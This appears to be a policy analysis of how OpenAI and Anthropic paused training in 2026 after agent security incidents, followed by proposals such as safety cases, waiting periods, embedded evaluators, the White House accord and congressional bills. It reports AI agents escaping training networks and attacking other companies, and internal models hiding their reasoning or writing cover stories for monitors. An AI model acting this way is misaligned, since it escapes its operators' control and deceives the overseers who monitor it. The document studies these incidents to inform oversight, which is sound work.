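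The August repairs did not prevent the September 20 incident, in which an agent in training gained limited internet access. This time OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. It resumed both on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, according to its statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

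If that count is right, the pause began on the day of the incident. In June, OpenAI's staff had let a suspicious test continue, and in July they took about eight days after agents broke into Hugging Face to begin stopping the runs responsible. The quicker reaction is the best sign that the August work achieved something, but this was a single, smaller incident, and the dates come from OpenAI.

The damage in September was also much less than in July, but it is less clear that the repairs were the reason. The July agents were taking a hacking test, while the September agent was in ordinary training and might have done little harm even on the old network.

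OpenAI spent part of the 11 days having its own agents attack its defences. Some of the weaknesses they found had probably existed on August 28, when the company restarted its largest run. OpenAI could have met every requirement on its August list and still had weaknesses the list didn't cover. Having capable agents look for a way out tested the network better than checking it against written requirements, and it would have been more useful before the August restart.

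The company restarted in October after fixing the problems the agents had found, improving its systems for monitoring and shutdown, and cutting frontier training off from the live internet. It announced the restart on October 23, according to The Straits Times, so for about three weeks the public had no way of knowing that training had resumed, and other labs deciding whether to pause would not have known either.

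Three days before the restart, OpenAI proposed a stricter requirement in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It said labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that a particular activity is acceptably safe. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", so it was not claiming to have one for October 1.

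### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on the same day, September 28. KTVU reports that the company's researchers had raised safety concerns, and that OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

By November 25, less than two months after holding back GPT-6.1, OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra, which appears in a price comparison by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. OpenAI had therefore held back one version without giving up the product line. This may be how a release check should work, but that depends on whether GPT-6.2 keeps to its assigned scope better than GPT-6.1 did, and the higher version number is not evidence that it does.

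### Anthropic's pauses in the summer

After halting its cyber evaluations on July 23, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Other training continued while engineers improved the company's sandboxes and monitoring, and about 150 product engineers moved to security and related work.

Some people in the industry thought the open letter that lab employees published in July had directly caused the summer pauses at both labs. Fortune quotes Roon, a pseudonymous commentator many believe to be an OpenAI researcher, half-jokingly calling the pauses a success for the letter and adding, "Next time let's do it proactively". The letter may have helped, but both labs had also just discovered that their agents had attacked other companies. They would have had to stop some work anyway, because nobody can safely run hacking tests on a network they have just found to be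 open.

### The delay to Anthropic's next model

The November delay was closer to what Roon had asked for. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports Amodei as saying that Anthropic had no safety incident and no credible concern that one had occurred. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, mentions rumours that weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. The company has not confirmed the rumours, and some experts thought they were overblown. They are a poor reason to doubt Amodei's explanation, though it rests on his word.

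Press reports mixed up several measures. Anthropic's six-week delay applies to pretraining, so there is no finished model to release. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, wrongly describes it as a delay to a model's public release and its use by employees. In a passage that Johnson quotes, Amodei describes two other measures. Anthropic "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests. It also limited internal use of one unnamed frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls.

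It is hard to tell what the hold on releases changed, because Amodei gives no dates for it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Claude Haiku 5.5 in October, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). The hold might have delayed the November models or begun after them. Either way, customers got a new model every month that autumn, so nobody outside Anthropic could have seen the company holding anything back.

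Anthropic had already moved dozens of people indefinitely from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models) teams to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It is now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior technical leaders. The people who moved in the summer built products, so their absence mostly delayed new features, but the people moving now build the models themselves. If they stay away, the effect will last well beyond January and could easily be larger than the effect of the six weeks. How much larger depends on how many people remain on those teams.

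Some of the labs' new work goes further than the repairs that security practitioners had in mind, and addresses problems that even a perfectly secure network would not solve. Mathur reports that Anthropic is improving its training environments and pretraining data to make models better aligned. Before using a significant new algorithm in training, Anthropic also assesses whether it would make models less safe or harder to monitor.

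None of this binds Anthropic. Parekh notes that Amodei calls the steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. In February, according to Axios, Anthropic withdrew an earlier commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. Nine months later it voluntarily delayed a model, which is to its credit, but it has also shown that it can change its mind about such commitments.

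### Staff who think the strongest models are unsafe to release

Six days before Amodei's essay, more than two dozen unnamed people described a more serious problem. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees of the two labs no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. The sources said these models had been difficult, and sometimes impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some hid their reasoning entirely, while others wrote a "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

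People inside and outside the labs were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use or stop training new ones. Insiders disagreed about whether the problems were fixable. Several employees of frontier labs said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some people with direct knowledge of the models feared executives would put profits first.

"Many" could mean almost any number. Two dozen sources is a lot for a news story and enough to establish that the argument is real, but not all of them were employees, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. The report also doesn't specify which models misbehaved, in what tests or how often. It is consistent, though, with the outside tests in which GPT-6 Astra wrote down less of its reasoning when watched.

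Neither company denied it. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and pointed to the delay in pretraining. The models that attacked Hugging Face included one that OpenAI never meant to release, so Anthropic's answer is right, and it weakens the case for keeping models inside the labs.

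Parekh points out that lab staff use these models far more intensively than customers do. One research run at Anthropic produced 31 million tokens (the pieces of words a model reads and writes) in about 36 hours, roughly ten times what the most generous consumer subscription would allow in that time. Staff may therefore encounter dangers that ordinary subscribers won't. But Parekh puts the cost of such a run at about $1,250 at public prices, which many companies and criminals could afford if the model were on sale.

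The report drew political reactions within a day. Representative Casar said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to delay action until the following year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Neither lab announced that it would stop training. Amodei wrote the following week that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but that he believes it can. Some of the people Mills spoke to evidently disagree, and Amodei did not say what evidence would change his mind.

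### What the pauses cost

OpenAI has not given a figure for its costs, but experts told Fortune that the computing power it used to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is a small sum for a frontier lab, and it excludes the larger cost of researchers and chips that could not do their usual work.

The lost time can be roughly estimated. Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models stopped for two weeks in the summer and 11 days in September, which makes 25 of the 72 days between July 21 and October 1. If the company made no progress on those days, and otherwise kept to the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's capabilities index, it lost

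14 × 25/365 ≈ 1 point

This is about a third of its 2.8-point lead over Google in the spring. The real loss was probably smaller, since other research continued throughout the first pause and staff could write code and plan experiments during both pauses.

Over a year, permanent safeguards may reduce a lab's research more than both of OpenAI's pauses did. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed for the model activity it watches. A lab with a fixed number of chips could then do only about 83% (1/1.2) as much of that activity. Over a year, that loss equals about 61 days of work. The company as a whole would lose less than this, because the monitoring doesn't cover everything a lab does. Pretraining in particular involves no tool use to monitor.

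There is no clear sign that rivals gained ground from the pauses. The autumn releases by Anthropic and Google are not evidence of it, because most of the work on a model happens well before it goes on sale. By the end of November, OpenAI and Anthropic were charging the same price for GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, which at least suggests that neither had fallen far behind. Any effect of Anthropic's delay would not appear until well into 2027, when the delayed model would otherwise have been ready.

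### Whether the pauses made anyone safer

Nobody can say what would have happened without the pauses. No similar lab kept training under the same conditions with the same faults, and the labs changed their networks, monitors, staffing and training at the same time. Even a long period without known incidents would prove little, since a lab can miss a break-in for months.

OpenAI could provide a partial comparison by repeating the test it ran in September. If the same team of agents attacked the research network every few months, and the company published how many ways out they found and how long they took, outsiders could see whether the defences were improving. The agents would get better too, so the company would have to keep an older model on the team as a constant. METR or another evaluator could run the test, which would address the objection that OpenAI was assessing its own defences.

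Siegler (2026) wrote in August, in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, that cynics might see the pauses as an attempt to shut out competitors, a way to control spending before a stock market listing, or the result of a shortage of computing power. A lab that had run out of chips could describe the resulting delay as caution, and outsiders would have difficulty telling the difference. But OpenAI made real repairs during its pauses and disclosed embarrassing weaknesses afterwards, which it would be unlikely to do just to disguise a chip shortage.

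The repairs are also why both sides can cite these pauses in their favour. Advocates of slowing down can point out that the largest labs stopped important work and survived. Security practitioners can reply that the labs stopped to fix their networks, as any company would after a break-in, and returned to full speed afterwards. How the pauses ended fits the practitioners' description better. OpenAI restarted in August when its new requirements were in place, and in October when it had repaired the flaws its agents found. It did not wait for researchers to explain why hundreds of agents had joined an attack they knew to be wrong.

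The practitioners preferred repairs without a slowdown, but that did not happen either. OpenAI had to move projects to new environments before it could run them safely, and the work stopped during the move. A lab can hardly make repairs this large to a network full of running agents without slowing down.

The pauses of the summer and autumn provide much less evidence about the problems that Mills's sources described. Engineers rebuilt a sandbox in two weeks, but nobody knows how long it would take to stop a model from hiding its reasoning, and no lab has yet paused long enough to find out whether extra time helps. Anthropic's delay could come closer to answering that question, because Amodei has made the January start depend on progress in alignment as well as security, though he has not said how much progress would be enough.

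## Rules that tie further development to safeguards

Anthropic's condition for starting pretraining in January is a simple example of a conditional rule, which lets a lab continue development only while specified safeguards are in place. A complete rule has a trigger that brings it into force, a safeguard the lab must have, someone who checks the safeguard, and a consequence if the safeguard is missing. Anthropic's rule has a trigger (the start of pretraining), a checker (Anthropic itself) and a consequence (a longer delay), but it does not define the safeguard.

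A complete rule might work as follows. Before a lab trains a new model as an agent, testers measure how well the model can break into computers. If it scores above an agreed level, the lab must keep it on a network with no external connection, and an outside team spends two weeks looking for a way out. If the team finds one, training can't start until engineers have closed it and the team has tried again. The rule would delay training by two weeks, plus any time needed for repairs and retesting. Security practitioners would get the repairs they want, and people who want slower development would get a pause that a lab can't end just by promising to do better.

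### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, is the best-known attempt by a lab to write such a rule for itself. It required certain levels of security for model weights and protection against misuse for each dangerous capability it listed, such as being able to help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon. Anthropic did the checking itself and promised to pause if its safeguards fell short.

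The policy led Anthropic to adopt its stricter weight security and biological filters in May 2025, because the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the biological threshold.

The third version, in force since February 24, 2026, weakened the consequence. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It now relies on a published roadmap of safety goals and on regular risk reports. Nathan Calvin's list of complaints about Anthropic, which Mowshowitz reprints, includes the dropped pledge and a second, weaker framework that Anthropic wrote to supplement the policy. Calvin says this framework has no binding provisions on internal use.

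Amodei defends both changes as necessary for flexibility. He has a point, since a careful lab that stops alone may lose the lead to a careless one. But the exception applies when the race is close, which is when a lab is most tempted to neglect safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race, a leader that knows its rivals' capabilities already takes precautions in proportion to its lead. A pledge that holds only while a lab is well ahead may therefore add little to what the lab would do anyway.

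### Safety cases

OpenAI proposed in September that labs document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it, which puts the burden of proof on the lab. Under a simple capability threshold, training continues unless tests find something dangerous. The difference matters most when nobody can tell how dangerous a model is, as with GPT-6 Astra. A capability threshold might have let the lab continue training Astra, even though the lab could hardly have written a convincing safety case.

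A safety case breaks a large claim into smaller ones that a reader can check. A lab that claims its agents cannot harm outside systems during a training run might argue that the network has no route out, that monitors would catch an agent looking for one, and that staff would then stop the run in time. As evidence, it could give the results of attacks on its own network, the share of planted escape attempts that the monitors caught, and the record of a shutdown drill. OpenAI's tests this autumn would have counted against the first claim, because its agents found ways out of the network.

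The proposal has a clear trigger, but OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, so a lab might satisfy the proposal with a much weaker document. Someone outside the project also needs the power to reject a bad safety case. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers had recently completed a safety case for the Nimrod. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that they had treated the safety case as a box-ticking exercise because they assumed an aircraft with a 30-year record was safe anyway.

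### Amodei's five principles

In his second essay, Amodei outlines a law that would impose conditions on every frontier lab. It has five principles, which Common Dreams summarises:

1. Companies must assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally.
2. Independent testers must examine models, and the government can block those it considers unsafe.
3. Outside evaluators work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
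4. A powerful new model must wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before it helps to develop its successor.
5. Companies must meet safety thresholds before they advance their models further.

The fifth principle is the conditional rule itself, and the second and third provide for people to check it. The first principle matters because many existing requirements apply only when a company releases a model, but the break-ins of 2026 happened during training and testing.

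Dario Amodei's essay builds on a framework that Anthropic published in June. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework would cover developers that train a model with more than 10^25 computing operations and either have more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. Amodei compared the agency that would oversee them to the Federal Aviation Administration, which must approve an aircraft design before the aircraft can carry passengers.

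Amodei now wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could adopt stricter rules in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with the law. Mowshowitz agrees with both points but adds that liability alone is not enough, partly because a company can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI likes many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will support them in Congress. He says the only federal bill the company had backed as of November was a draft from October that would have overridden certain state laws. The draft would also have let the government block a dangerous model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei has accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft better. Bullock suggests testing the company by writing the strong bill that the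 essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

The opposite objection is that the plan gives officials too much power. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam argues that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the regulators who would hold a kill switch over it. An agency that can block a model could use that power to punish a company the government dislikes or protect one it favours. This risk is a good reason to make the agency explain its decisions publicly and to allow appeals to the courts. It is a weaker reason to leave the decision to the companies, since they also have their own interests and the public can't vote them out.

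### The waiting period

Anthropic's 14-day waiting period applies to any newly trained model that advances the frontier, but exempts safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running away. The wait also gives people time to study the new model before it influences the next one.

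If a lab needs *w* days of work to build each model and then waits *d* days, it can produce at most

365/(*w* + *d*) generations a year

The following table gives the result for a lab that takes 120 days over each model, and for one whose AI has cut the work to ten days:

| Work per generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
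| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

Both working times are invented, and the formula assumes that all work on the next model stops during the wait. In practice, staff would keep working with older models, so the wait would slow a lab less than the formula suggests.

Anthropic's 14-day wait would change little at a moderate pace of development, but would more than halve the number of generations if each one took ten days of work. A 90-day wait would prevent the most extreme acceleration. But a lab that cut its working time per generation from 120 days to ten would still produce slightly more generations with a 90-day wait than it did before without a wait. The rule also limits only the number of generations, and each could bring a larger improvement than the last. This supports Andrew Yoon's claim to TechCrunch that Amodei's plan would still let the industry get "dangerously close to the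 line" of full recursive self-improvement, which Amodei opposes.

The wait also has to be long enough for what people are meant to do during it. A security team could probably check a model's permissions in two weeks. But Anthropic took about seven months to notice one of its own break-ins, so 14 days without a reported problem would be weak evidence of safety if nobody was examining the model closely.

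The exemption for safety work is sensible because a model that finds flaws in its own safeguards is useful immediately. But research often improves both safety and capability. A better training environment can teach a model to cheat less and to write better programs. Anthropic itself decides whether its work counts as safety or capability research, and whether a model advances the frontier. A lab under a legal waiting period would have a strong incentive to decide both in its own favour, so someone else should decide the doubtful cases.

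### Evaluators inside the lab

An embedded evaluator could do that job. On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had given six researchers from METR company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff can share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The researchers do not have access to customers' data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture. Excluding architecture could matter because a model's design helps determine how much of its reasoning appears as text that a monitor can read.

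METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. These terms are much better than those of the summer's investigation at OpenAI, where the company could remove any non-public information.

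CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites an earlier Reuters report that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. The day before Anthropic announced the access, METR had proposed that developers also allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and say what evaluators were not allowed to see.

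Anthropic gives evaluators one of three tiers of access, and so far only METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in this tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

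OpenAI has promised a similar approach, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Unlike embedded evaluators, who stay at the company, this year's outside reviews of OpenAI had end dates. They were a six-day investigation and a pilot review of its safeguards.

Practitioners disagree about how much Anthropic's arrangement is worth. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, John Strand calls it the best news he has seen all week and hopes it becomes standard. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs also welcomes it, but warns that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic cites the supervision of large banks as its model, but those banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure.

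Krell is right about the numbers. When Anthropic widened its search for break-ins, it went through 481 million records. Six people each reading one record a minute for eight hours a day would need more than 450 years to read them all. They could sample the records or use AI to read them, as the investigators at OpenAI did over the summer, but then they would have to check the AI's work.

Anthropic says that a good evaluator must be independent of the lab and able to tell when a test has failed, for example because the model is only pretending to be aligned. Yet labs still choose who evaluates them. An evaluator who finds a serious fault can publish it but, as Anthropic describes the arrangement, cannot stop a training run. Publicity can embarrass a company into acting, but an agent may escape before the company acts.

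### The White House accord

The rules described so far are all either proposals or promises by a single company. On September 29, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Despite its name, the accord covers ordinary frontier models. An executive order of the same day told the government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows.

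The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the accord. Companies that train and deploy frontier models agree to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to ensure the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Each company will have an internal team check that these controls work and an outside auditor or evaluator assess them independently. A committee of independent board members will oversee the controls and checks and make sure the company fixes any problems.

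This is close to what security practitioners had asked for, and it applies to training as well as to products on sale. But the accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It also sets no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can pick an auditor and agree with it on what to examine. The companies have promised to fix the problem if they fail an audit, but not to stop work in the meantime. The signatories acknowledge that it may make sense to turn these steps into law.

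### The FRONTIER Act

Two bills in Congress would create legal duties. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on July 23. It would cover any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that operations used in later substantial modifications count towards the total. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, 100,000 chips would reach this figure in about 29 days.

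The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan would have to cover the security of model weights, incident response and release decisions, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026). The largest developers would also have to hire outside auditors licensed by the Department of Commerce. A lab that hires its own auditor may look for a lenient one, but the government could revoke the licence of an auditor whose work proved unreliable.

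The bill's strongest power would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model or limit its use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. PolicyRisk summarises the bill's definition of such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The known damage from the Hugging Face attack was far below both figures, so the Secretary might have had no grounds to act.

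Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent auditing of AI, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps earlier. This conflicts with Le Pogam's worry about regulators, because officials who can act only when a catastrophe is imminent have fewer chances to abuse their power. They may also act too late, however. A condition known in advance eases the conflict somewhat. If the law bars agents from training on a network until an outside team has tried to escape from it, officials have less room for favouritism and don't have to wait for an emergency.

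The bill would also replace frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to Trahan's office, cited in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Amodei wants states to keep the power to go further. In mid-September the bill was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said a combined AI package could be ready for a floor vote in December.

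### The Sanders–Casar bill

A bill that Senator Sanders and Representative Casar introduced on September 23 would impose a pause until a new federal department had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. Companies would then need federal approval before deploying advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Superintelligence would remain illegal whatever safeguards a company had.

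People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* quotes Casar as saying the bill would also immediately halt AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of people. Amodei's waiting period would only delay that work.

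The end of the pause depends on the government's progress, so a lab with excellent security couldn't resume any sooner than a careless one. Labs therefore get no reward for making repairs during the pause, although they would need those repairs to get approval afterwards.

Neither bill had become law by the start of December. If Congress doesn't pass them before its current term ends on January 3, 2027, they lapse and their sponsors have to reintroduce them. A law may have better chances in the next Congress, which will have a Democratic majority, but Trump could still veto it, as Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* points out.

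The accord and the bills compare with Amodei's outline as follows:

| | Trigger | Main duty | Enforcement | Security or pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Training and deploying frontier models | Controls, outside audits and board oversight | None in law | Security |
| FRONTIER Act | Training with more than 10^26 operations | Published risk plan, weight security and audits | Emergency suspension; auditors can lose their licences | Security, with pace limited only in an emergency |
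| Sanders–Casar bill | Advanced AI development | Pause until federal rules exist; no superintelligence | Prison and dissolution | Pace first, then both |
| Amodei's outline | Training, internal use or further advance of frontier models | Risk assessments, tests, a waiting period and safety thresholds | Government can block a model | Both |

### Thresholds that move

Anyone who can rewrite a rule can weaken it when it becomes burdensome, as Anthropic did with its scaling policy. A small change in wording can be enough. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Under their later press release, AI must exceed human performance across most domains to qualify. A lawyer could argue that today's best models already meet the earlier definition,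 in which case the bill would ban existing products.

A fixed computing threshold can also weaken as training becomes more efficient. If labs became twice as efficient each year, after three years a model that now takes 10^26 operations would take only 1.25 × 10^25, and a lab could train it without triggering the FRONTIER Act. The bill therefore lets regulators adjust the threshold, and Anthropic's June framework would eventually replace computing power with tests of capability. Regulators could also raise a threshold under pressure from the industry. To guard against this, any loosening could be delayed by six months so that a lab could not use it for a training run it was about to start.

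### Safeguards on paper

Capability tests are harder to apply than a limit on computing power. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected to a different framework, arguing that there are no agreed methods for measuring recursive self-improvement or loss of control. That framework left a government centre to develop the methods later, together with the companies it would measure. The same objection applies to Amodei's safety thresholds, but much less to a requirement that a test network have no internet connection, because an inspector can check that directly.

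Even a good test can mislead if a lab can keep retaking it. Suppose that an unsafe system has a 10% chance of passing. If the lab makes a trivial change after each failure and tries again, and the results are independent, the chance that the system has passed within seven tries is

1 − 0.9^7 ≈ 52%

A rule should therefore require labs to report every attempt. An embedded evaluator could help, because someone with an employee's access is more likely to hear about the six failures than someone who receives only the final report. Evaluators should also check that a safeguard runs everywhere it should, because Anthropic's biological filters did not.

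### Labs that never agreed

A voluntary rule doesn't apply to a company that hasn't accepted it. The White House accord has six signatories, none of them Chinese. The FRONTIER Act would apply more widely, to any entity in American interstate or foreign commerce that trains a large enough model. That could include a Chinese lab with American customers, but American inspectors would have little chance of getting into its data centres.

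A lab that accepts a conditional rule can still lose ground to rivals that don't. But it can limit the loss, as it couldn't under a fixed delay, by making its repairs before the rule requires them.
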